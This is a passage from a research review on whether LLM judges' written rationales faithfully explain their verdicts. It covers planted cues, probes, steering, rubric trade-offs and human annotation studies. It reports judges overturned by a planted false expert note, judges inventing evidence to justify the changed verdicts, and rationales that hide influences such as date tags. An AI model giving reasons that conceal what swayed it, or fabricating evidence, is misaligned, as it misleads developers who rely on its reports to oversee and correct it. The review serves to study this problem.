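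The zero is also suspicious because the search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "permanently", which would probably turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may not have worked as intended, and reading a sample of the reasoning would show whether it did. Even if the zero is right, the judge's verdicts barely changed, so there was little influence to mention. Marioriyad and colleagues' results are much stronger evidence of unreported influence.

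### Newer judges that can check the evidence

Newer judges still follow misleading cues, even when they can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models as judges of whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's earlier one. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset.

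In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 rows of a database, then failed the agent because of the note. A panel of three language models compared the judges' work with and without the note, and classified 67% of Claude Sonnet's wrongly changed verdicts and 75% of Claude Opus's as cases like this one, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In the rest, the judge stopped investigating too soon, or invented evidence or a requirement to support its new verdict.

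A developer with the full record of the database case could see that the judge's findings contradicted its verdict. A one-sentence reason stored with the label might hide the contradiction. The invented evidence is worse, because the judge gave a false reason as well as being swayed by the note.

Deferring to an expert can help, and notes that favored the correct verdict corrected 30% of Sonnet's wrong ones. But the developer still needs to know that the verdict came from the note. When Sonnet was warned that earlier reviews might be unreliable, notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, down from 30%.

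Judges can also rely on a normally trustworthy source without saying so. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether cited documents were still in force, using the texts and a line from the publisher's record. When researchers deleted some entries from the record, the judges, usually without comment, caught markedly fewer replaced documents than they did from the texts alone. This happened even when the line contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. Once the researchers marked the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges regained most of the lost detections.

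### Is leaving out a cue unfaithful?

An explanation can omit a cue and still give true reasons. For example, a judge swayed by both clarity and a 2025 tag could truthfully cite clarity alone. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests with planted hints confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A language model's answer results from a huge number of calculations, so no short text could list everything that affected it.

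Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and mostly from small models. In their main experiments, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when the researchers replaced such an explanation with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint. So the written reasoning had been affecting the answer, even though it left out the hint.

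They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question without the hint, and $c$ is the reasoning the model wrote for it. The reasoning $c_h$ is what the model wrote when it saw the hint but did not mention it, $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, pasting $c_h$ in after the original question raised $p_h$ in all three small models on all three sets of questions, which suggests that this reasoning affects the answer.

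This is good evidence that the reasoning was not composed purely after the answer was chosen, but it should not reassure a developer much. It means the hint slanted the argument, which then helped produce the answer. A reader sees what looks like an independent case for the conclusion.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 16 explanations for the same question. The probability that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one small model but below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, generating more explanations hardly raised this probability for the small models. A preference dataset usually stores one rationale per judge, so its readers don't see cues that another attempt might have mentioned.

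The defence is even weaker for Marioriyad and colleagues' judges. They gave their verdicts before their reasons, so the tags could not have influenced the verdicts through the reasons. The verdicts also show that some of the reasons were more than incomplete. When swapping the tags reverses a verdict, the judge has picked each response once. Without tags it would have picked one or the other, so the tags changed exactly one of the two verdicts.

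GPT-4o's 30-point shift on factual answers means that at least 30 of 100 pairs reversed. At least 30 of its 200 rationales, or 15%, therefore explained a verdict it would not have given without the date tags, and none of them mentioned a date. The merits they cited may have been real and may have counted in the response's favour, but without the tags the judge would have preferred the other response. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the same calculation gives more than a third of the rationales.

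Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests usefully measure whether a model reports a known influence. This is what matters to someone looking for bias. Marioriyad and colleagues warn that audits based on rationales would "substantially under-detect" a preference for certain sources. A developer could read a thousand rationales that truthfully cite clarity without learning that the judge also favours recent dates, and so would have no reason to remove the dates from the prompt.

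Once the developer suspects that the dates affect the verdicts, they can measure the effect with a swap test, without using any rationales. Knowing what to suspect is harder, so some researchers are automating the search for influences that judges do not mention.

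## Does an LLM judge's verdict follow from what it writes?

Some tests compare a judge's verdict with its own writing, so they don't require a suspected cue. One checks whether the model's answer was fixed before it wrote any reasons, which is often true of small language models on easy questions. Another checks whether the verdict follows from the scores and criticisms the judge wrote down, and judges often pick winners that their own scores do not support. Neither finding holds for every task, and reasoning matters more when a question takes several steps to answer.

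### Taking the reasoning away

In an early-answer test, a researcher cuts a model's reasoning short, or removes it, and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the missing text to reach it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran this test on five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether something was an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from a few premises. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with three dots. They also had GPT-5 slightly edit the original reasoning so that it pointed to the wrong answer.

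The table gives averages over the five models. The last column belongs to a different test, explained below.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning falsified | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 | 7% | 68% | 0.996 |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 | 1% | 18% | 0.996 |
| Sports | +9.4 | 24% | 36% | 0.910 |
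| Logical deduction | +9.7 | 6% | 32% | 0.748 |

Removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer, except on questions about sports. But falsified reasoning changed two thirds of the answers about anachronisms, so reasoning that a model did not need can still mislead it. The falsified text was about as long as the original, so the answers changed because of its content, not just because of the amount of computation.

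An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model reached it early. The model might have computed it only when prompted for an answer. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell the difference.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these activations, in this case the answer the model will eventually give.

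Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began to write. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The resulting direction, $\mathbf{w}$, points from "no" towards "yes". The probe score in the table, computed on 500 new questions, is the probability that the activations for a random "yes" question line up with $\mathbf{w}$ more closely than those for a random "no" question. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

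The probe predicted answers about anachronisms and social acceptability almost perfectly before the model had written any reasons. It did much worse on logical deduction, even though removing the reasoning had changed only 6% of those answers. Because these results conflict, an early-answer test should not be the only evidence that a model decided early.

Predicting the answer from activations is also limited evidence, because the activations might not contain the answer itself. If they represented only that an iPhone at Iwo Jima is impossible, that would be enough to predict the answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes pick up general concepts like this rather than a specific record of "my answer is no". They still call the result a pre-committed answer because the concept and the question together determine what the model will say.

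### Pushing the model towards the other answer

If $\mathbf{w}$ affects the answer, moving the activations along it should change the answer. This is called steering. While the model wrote, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ in one layer:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$, because a hard push in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, and a guess reverses a yes-or-no answer half the time. Pushing along $\mathbf{w}$ reversed more answers than the random pushes did, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

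The written reasons often changed to suit the new answer. One model, pushed to accept a sentence about sport as plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The researchers call it confabulation when a model invents a false premise that would justify its answer. In other cases, the model kept its true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected a statement saying so.

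Most of the steered texts were messier than these examples. In a random sample of 200, a language model classified 47 as confabulations, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both faults. The number with both faults suggests that steering often damaged the steered model's ability to reason. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly, without altering any earlier decision.

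The experiment is good evidence that a model can argue for an answer that someone has imposed on it. It provides little evidence about how often models choose an answer first and then argue for it when no one has imposed one.

### Probes inside judges

Those models were answering questions, not comparing responses. In the closest work on judges, *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes on the activations of 50 open-weight judges. One of their benchmarks, LLMBar, contains pairs in which the response that looks better is worse. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes matched them 84.6% of the time.

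Much of that gap comes from length, because always picking the shorter response would have scored 79.9% on these pairs. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. The probes' advantage was much smaller on HH-RLHF, an ordinary preference dataset, where they scored 56.3% and the judges 55.1%. The judges scored 58.2% when the researchers averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses.

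These probes predicted what humans preferred, whereas the probes of Cox and colleagues predicted what the model itself would answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information that a probe can find, information that affects the verdict, and information that the judge actually used to decide. They show the first two but not the third.

They also edited the activations of 41 judges by copying in values from another run. In the typical judge, these edits began to change the verdict 58% of the way through the network's layers, although the verdict could not be read off directly until 91%. The verdict therefore takes shape before the last layers. But all the layers run before the judge produces its next word, so the result doesn't show whether a judge decides before it writes a critique. A direct test would record a generative reward model's activations after it had read both responses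 and before it began its critique, then try to predict its verdict from them.

Indirect evidence suggests that LLM judges could often do without the writing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each decision model was compared with three LLM judges on nine sets of human judgements, and was significantly less accurate in at most six of those 27 comparisons.

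The two kinds of judge also made the same mistakes. When Jev, one of the decision models, was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Reasoning before the verdict evidently did not prevent these errors. This does not prove that the LLM judges ignored their reasoning, since two judges can reach the same wrong answer in different ways.

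### When the reasoning does the work

By contrast, logical deduction was the task on which reasoning improved accuracy the most and the probes did worst. Cox and colleagues infer that the models were working out the answer as they wrote, in which case the text was part of how they reached it.

The same may be true of models trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues tested one, GPT-OSS-20B, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the probe scored above 0.9. Steering hardly changed any answers, even on anachronisms. An answer that a probe can predict in advance may therefore still depend on the reasoning that follows, although this kind of steering may also be too crude for reasoning models.

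Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that language models do most of their reasoning in their activations and that the text shows only part of it. Wang accepts that written reasoning is informative when a task requires explicit steps, but warns against treating higher accuracy as proof that the words matter. In some experiments, models kept much of the benefit of reasoning when meaningless filler replaced the written reasoning, presumably because the extra words gave them more computation.

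*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without first writing an explanation, on both easy and hard comparisons. Writing the explanation evidently affected their verdicts, but the result doesn't show that the explanations gave the real reasons for the verdicts.

Some judging tasks need explicit steps, such as checking a long calculation, tracing what a program returns, comparing a response's claims with several documents, or applying a strict rule to many scores. An error in one of these steps will often carry through to the verdict, and a developer who reads the reasoning can find it.

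Deciding which of two stories is more engaging is probably more like judging whether an action is socially acceptable. Reasoning did not improve accuracy on that task, and the probes could predict nearly every answer in advance. This extrapolates from small models and yes-or-no questions, but if it holds for judges, their reasoning will be least informative about taste and tone, where preference labels matter most.

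### Predicting the verdict from the judge's own scores

Many judges score the responses on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. A developer can then test whether the verdict follows from the scores, even without access to the judge's activations.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call their measure schematic adherence. They used the 500 requests in the Arena-Hard benchmark. Each judge compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of request, and then gave a verdict on a five-point scale. The researchers fitted a regression to the results:

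$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $o_i$ is the verdict on pair $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is that criterion's weight in the regression, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error left unexplained by the scores. $R^2$ compares the regression's predictions $\hat{o}_i$ with always predicting the average verdict $\bar{o}$. It is 1 if the scores predict every verdict exactly and 0 if they predict no better than the average. The researchers also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever fitted better.

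| Judge | Reasoning mode | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | none | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | none | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B | off | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | on | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | off | 0.10–0.13 |

With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-R1-32B gave criterion scores that explained little more than a tenth of the variation in its verdicts, so a developer could have learned very little from the scores about the reasons for those verdicts.

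### What a low R² can mean

A judge that follows its own scores perfectly can still get a low $R^2$, so a low $R^2$ doesn't necessarily mean that the judge ignored them. Suppose a judge decides coding questions on correctness alone and creative writing questions on style alone. Half the questions are of each kind, and the two scores are unrelated and vary equally. A single regression has to use the same weights for every question, so it gives each criterion a weight of 0.5 and reaches an $R^2$ of 0.5. With five kinds of question, each decided on a different criterion, $R^2$ would fall to 0.2. Feuer and colleagues encouraged judges to vary their criteria in this way by asking them to consider what mattered in each domain.

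However, they also found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If scores for individual pairs are that strongly correlated, it hardly matters which criterion the judge relies on, and $R^2$ in the two-criterion example would be about 0.97. Changes in the weights could then explain very little of DeepSeek's result. They remain a plausible explanation if the high correlations appear only when the scores are averaged over many pairs.

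Missed answers can also lower $R^2$, because the software recorded "no preference" when it could not find an answer in a judge's output. If a judge followed its scores exactly but the software missed 30% of its overall verdicts at random, $R^2$ would drop to about 0.7. A developer should check how often the software missed answers before attributing a low $R^2$ to the judge.

These gaps may come from the benchmark itself, for example if its criteria don't suit its questions. A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), attributes them mainly to the benchmark's design. The design can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B got very different results on the same benchmark, and turning on DeepSeek's reasoning mode more than doubled its $R^2$.

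A high $R^2$ also doesn't show that the scores produced the verdict. It could come from a halo effect in the judge, like the one that may have shaped the human scores in MultiPref. Correlations above 0.93 between supposedly different criteria fit this explanation.

Combining verdicts into a ranking of models also hides the problem. When Feuer and colleagues converted GPT-4o-mini's judgements into Elo ratings, its scores explained almost 100% of the variation in the ratings. A ranking that the scores explain well is therefore no evidence that the individual verdicts followed from those scores.

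### When the scores do not pick a winner

A regression describes hundreds of verdicts together, so it can't show whether a particular one was justified. In the study that includes the MultiPref audit, Pan and colleagues give a way to check a single verdict. Their example is the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Response B is a single short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and a response scores 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each it misses.

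| Criterion | A | B | A − B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers two ways to get there | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about cost | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends just one way | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Is no longer than 12 words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total** | | | | **A 0.70, B 0.30** | **A 0.30, B 0.70** |

With the first weighting, A gets 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B gets 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The second weighting reverses the result. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes the scores.

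To generalize this, Pan and colleagues calculate A's lead under every weighting that the rubric permits:

$$\Big[\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \textstyle\sum_k w_k x_k,\;\; \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k\Big]$$

Here $x_k$ is the difference A − B on criterion $k$, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of permitted weightings. The scores support a verdict for A only if the whole range is above zero, and for B only if it is all below zero. In the travel example, the range runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so they support neither verdict. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge picks a winner anyway and doesn't mention the trade-off it made.

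A judge's rationale can include accurate scores for every criterion but omit the deciding factor, the relative importance of the criteria. A developer could check all four scores for the campus question, find nothing wrong, and still not know why A won.

### How often judges choose without saying why

Pan and colleagues built the TradeoffBench test to measure this. In its main experiment, judges saw only whether A was better, B was better or the two were the same on each of five criteria, not the responses themselves. The instructions set the same cautious rule as the MultiPref audit and told judges to answer "underdetermined" if each response was better on at least one criterion. They also forbade judges to invent weights or count which response won more criteria.

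Six open-weight judges, with any reasoning mode turned off, correctly judged all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 ties. But on the 1,345 pairs with conflicting evidence, they often broke the rule by picking a winner. The rate ranged from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

Many of these picks depended on position rather than on a hidden view about which criteria mattered. When the researchers swapped A and B, only 577 of the 2,233 unsupported picks, about a quarter, went to the same response again. All 577 favoured the response that was ahead on more criteria, a method the instructions had banned. GLM-4-9B picked the same letter both times for 766 of the pairs, so it chose a different response after the swap.

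Turning on the models' reasoning modes nearly eliminated the violations. In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning on, using every possible combination of results for five criteria. The criteria conflict in 180 of these combinations. Each model judged each of the 180 in two orders, with three ways of writing the results and three repetitions, for a total of 9,720 judgements. Only 2 broke the rule. The models also judged every clear case correctly, so they were not just answering "underdetermined" every time. This judging task needs explicit steps, and the models wrote up to 1,511 tokens (words or parts of words) with reasoning on, compared with at most 17 with it off.

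The judges in that experiment had an explicit rule and ready-made scores. In the harder test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, with reasoning on, judged the actual texts of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. When the prompt did not specify how to handle trade-offs, it picked one in 176 of the 400 cases, even though its own scores showed a conflict every time.

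In 119 of the 400 cases (29.8%), the judge did not indicate how it had resolved the conflict. Of these answers, 52 contained only scores and a verdict, 46 described the criteria without weighing them, and 21 just stated an overall preference. The prompt allowed an explanation but didn't require one, which probably accounts for some of these omissions.

GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 5% of cases when each response was ahead on one criterion, 66% when the count was two to one, and 96% when it was four to one. Whenever it picked a winner in the uneven cases, it chose the response that led on more criteria. A developer with hundreds of these verdicts could infer that the judge was probably counting criteria, even if few of its answers said so.

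Counting criteria is a reasonable way to decide, since it gives them equal weight. It could still be a poor policy for a developer who thinks one factual error outweighs good formatting and brevity together. Requiring judges to answer "underdetermined" would avoid the problem but lose those labels. The alternative is to have the judge choose and state the trade-off it used.

GPT-6.1-sol stated the deciding consideration much more often when it judged real chatbot responses. Pan and colleagues gave it 73 pairs from MultiPref in both orders, again without saying how to settle trade-offs. It picked a winner despite a conflict in its own scores 36 times, and stated the deciding consideration in 29 of them. TradeoffBench's short artificial answers may give a judge less to discuss, so the 29.8% measured there should not be taken as the rate for ordinary preference data.

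Following the rule also doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. The researchers selected pairs on which four people had all reported a conflict between the criteria. With the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still declared a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements of these pairs. Each verdict followed from its own scores, but those scores didn't show the conflict that the four people had reported.

### Do critiques support their verdicts?

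In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether the critiques written by two smaller LLM judges supported their verdicts. The judges had decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria. GPT-OSS-120B received the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and marked the critique as inconsistent if it contradicted the verdict, failed to justify it or was too vague to support it.

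In seven of the eight settings, critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than critiques written before it. A judge can fit its critique to a verdict it has already given, so this consistency should not make a developer trust the later critiques more, although the researchers count it as a sign of better judgement. When the critique comes first, a contradiction shows that the verdict did not follow from the critique.

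True-or-false verdicts matched their critiques better than scores from 0 to 10 did in seven of the eight settings, perhaps because a critique can support "false" without making clear whether the answer deserves a 3 or a 5. The smaller judge, a 3-billion-parameter model, became substantially less consistent when it had to assess all the criteria at once, while the larger judge showed no clear pattern.

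A consistency check can catch only some unfaithful critiques. It would flag the one where the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then wrote that they weren't, but not the one claiming that Messi is a basketball player, because the verdict follows from that claim. A developer would have to check the facts to find that error.

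## Does asking for a reason change the label?

Asking for a reason can change the label, for better or worse. Students who had to explain their tastes before choosing a poster chose differently from students who didn't, and were less happy with their posters weeks later. But paid workers who had to support each judgement with a quotation were correct more often. LLM judges also tend to be more accurate when they reason before their verdict, though the gain depends heavily on the task.

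### Before the label or after it

A developer can collect labels alone, ask for a reason after each label, or ask for the reason first. Labels alone don't show why people chose as they did, but the need to explain hasn't affected their choices.

A reason written after the label can't have caused it, but the request for a reason can still affect the label. An annotator who sees an empty justification box may read the responses with the justification in mind, or change a score that is hard to defend. The request can also affect a language model's label, because the instruction to explain is in the prompt from the start.

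A reason written before the label is more likely to be faithful, because it can help to cause the label, but it can also change what the label measures. Suppose an annotator prefers the mood of story A but can't put that into words. Because she has to write something, she writes that story B has a clearer plot, and ends up choosing B. "Clearer plot" is the real reason for her label, because she would otherwise have chosen A, but the label no longer records which story she enjoyed more. On other tasks the same requirement would help. For example, an annotator comparing two programs may discover that the one she was about to choose doesn't work when she has to write down what it returns.

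### The poster experiment

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, believing that nobody would collect their answers. The other 21 wrote about their degree and career plans instead. Everyone then rated the posters and, while the experimenter was out of the room, chose one to take home as a surprise gift.

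At the end of the semester, an average of 25 days later, another experimenter reached 40 of them by phone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up, and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it.

| | Wrote reasons | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings (1 to 9) | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 3.9 |
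| Took home a painting | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Later satisfaction (standardized, average 0) | −0.26 | +0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues think that features which are easy to put into words count for more when people look for reasons. People can easily say that a cat is funny but struggle to say what makes a Monet appealing. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), while for the paintings the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). They then adopted the opinion that their reasons implied. At home they presumably went back to their usual way of looking at pictures and regretted the choice. When they chose, they liked their poster at least as much as the other group liked theirs, so writing reasons had not simply put them off posters in general.

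An assistant also coded how favourable each student's reasons were, and these scores correlated on average at 0.93 with the student's ratings of the posters. A developer who audited these records would find that the reasons and ratings agreed closely. Because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, we can tell that writing reasons changed some of the choices, so the agreement can't be entirely due to students inventing reasons to fit opinions they already had. Yet choices made after writing reasons were a poorer guide to which posters the students would want on their walls than choices made without writing them.

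This is a small experiment, and the difference in choices amounts to about seven people. The loss of satisfaction occurred mainly among students who had taken few art courses, which fits the theory, but the difference between them and the others was not statistically significant by itself. No direct replication seems to have been published. *On making the right choice* tested a related claim, that people choose better after being distracted than after deliberating, and did not find the effect in a large replication with 399 participants.

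*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), from the same research group, provides some support. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jams than students who did not. But someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, so the poster experiment measured later satisfaction instead.

Wilson and colleagues expected giving reasons to do no harm when the obvious reasons are also the real ones, as with a can opener. It does not always do harm with pictures either. In *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, Leisti and Häkkinen note that reasoning has made people's judgements more stable in a visual task with several attributes. Choosing between two programs is probably more like choosing a can opener, and choosing between two poems more like choosing a Monet. If so, writing reasons before choosing a label will do the most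 damage when the label is a matter of taste.

### Does a required reason make annotators more careful?

Dataset builders have a good argument for requiring reasons. A worker paid by the task can click an answer without thinking, but McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) suggested in *Why Is That Relevant?* that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the job properly.

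Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task they only gave a rating, and in the other they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. Five workers judged each page in each version, and both versions paid the same. The researchers then compared the ratings with existing expert judgements, ignoring the pasted sentences.

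| | Rating only | Rating with excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The excerpts were also useful for filtering judgements. When the researchers kept only judgements whose excerpts resembled another worker's, the accuracy of the combined answer rose from 92% to 96%.

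It is less clear why the labels improved. Workers may have thought harder, or careless workers may have stayed away. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the work, acknowledges that some people may have avoided, abandoned or rushed the version with excerpts because they expected it to be slow. *ER-Test* (2022) hints that deterrence matters. It first removed workers who submitted low-effort answers, such as empty ones. Agreement was then 0.74 when the remaining workers gave only a label and 0.70 when they also gave an explanation, so there was no sign of a benefit once the careless workers had been removed. However, the tasks differ and the gap is small.

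Preference rationales are also much easier to fake than excerpts. An annotator can write "more accurate and detailed" about almost any pair of responses in a few seconds. McDonnell and colleagues required excerpts partly because software can check that the words appear on the page. Earlier requests for free-form comments had produced a lot of unhelpful text.

Preference data usually has no answer key either. Agreement between annotators, which a developer might look at instead, can mislead. Two students drawn at random from Wilson and colleagues' control group would have taken the same kind of poster 90% of the time, compared with 52% in the group that wrote reasons. With different posters, the easily described features might have led everyone to the same kind, raising agreement without improving the choices.

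Preference labels can depend on how the question is asked. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score responses separately from 1 to 7 and had people compare the same responses directly. The two methods disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Some of this is ordinary noise, since people agreed with each other on only about 63% of the direct comparisons, and the 58% includes pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a preference. But the form of the question also seemed to change what people looked for. In one case, annotators gave the denser response a higher score but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. Requiring people to give a reason could plausibly have a similar effect.

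### Small judges with reasoning on and off

A developer can switch a language model's reasoning on or off and leave everything else the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, presenting every pair of responses in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

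| Type of pair | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The average gain is about 10 points, nearly all of it from difficult chat and from mathematics and code. On safety, the model scored 95.3% with a detailed rubric and reasoning off, which was better than it scored with reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on both difficult chat and safety, with or without reasoning.

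Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether a verdict stayed the same when they reversed the order of the responses, padded the worse one, or added a sentence such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one assistant. Averaged over six such changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict 85% of the time with reasoning off and 91% with it on. On difficult chat examples, however, statements about who had written a response swayed the model slightly more when it reasoned.

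Part of the gain in consistency follows from the gain in accuracy. A judge that is right 96% of the time across both orders can change at most about 8% of its verdicts when the order is swapped, because each change means one of the two verdicts is wrong. At 77% accuracy, up to 46% could change. So the model may have resisted distractions because it had worked out the right answer. The experiment doesn't test whether the written reasoning gave the real basis for the verdict, and a model can settle on a verdict before it writes any reasoning.

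### Five ways to tag the same summaries

Tapwal and colleagues had five small open-weight judges compare 1,000 pairs of summaries, and measured their explanations as well as their verdicts. In most of the tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries in a pair, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

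The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- **No label:** the texts alone.
- **True label:** a tag attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older method that copies sentences from the source. For the paraphrases this was true in name only.
- **Flipped label:** the same tags exchanged.
- **Empty badge:** a credible-looking tag that carries no information.
- **Later correction:** the flipped tags, followed by the true ones after the judge had answered.

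When the judges gave a verdict followed by a short explanation, they never declared a tie. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 they chose summary 1.

| Judge | No label | True label | Flipped label | Empty badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
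| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding tags had a large effect, but a simple preference for the language-model tag doesn't explain it. Such a preference would have moved the judges' choices to summary 2 when the tags were exchanged, but Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr chose summary 1 exactly as often as before, and the other two judges moved by only 10 and 20 points. In the paper's definitions, summary 2 is the favoured one under flipped labels, but in some of its captions, summary 1 is. The safest reading is that these judges were very unstable when any tag was present, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

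The later correction, which changed 76% to 85% of the verdicts, supports the same conclusion. Mistral and Zephyr had chosen summary 1 every time under both true and flipped labels, so the true labels alone can't explain why their verdicts then changed. Being corrected may itself have caused the changes.

To summarize shifts in verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues calculate how much of the movement away from the no-label results went towards the side that the tag favours:

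$$\text{anchoring} = \frac{\text{towards the favoured summary}}{\text{towards the favoured summary} + \text{towards the other} + \text{towards ties}}$$

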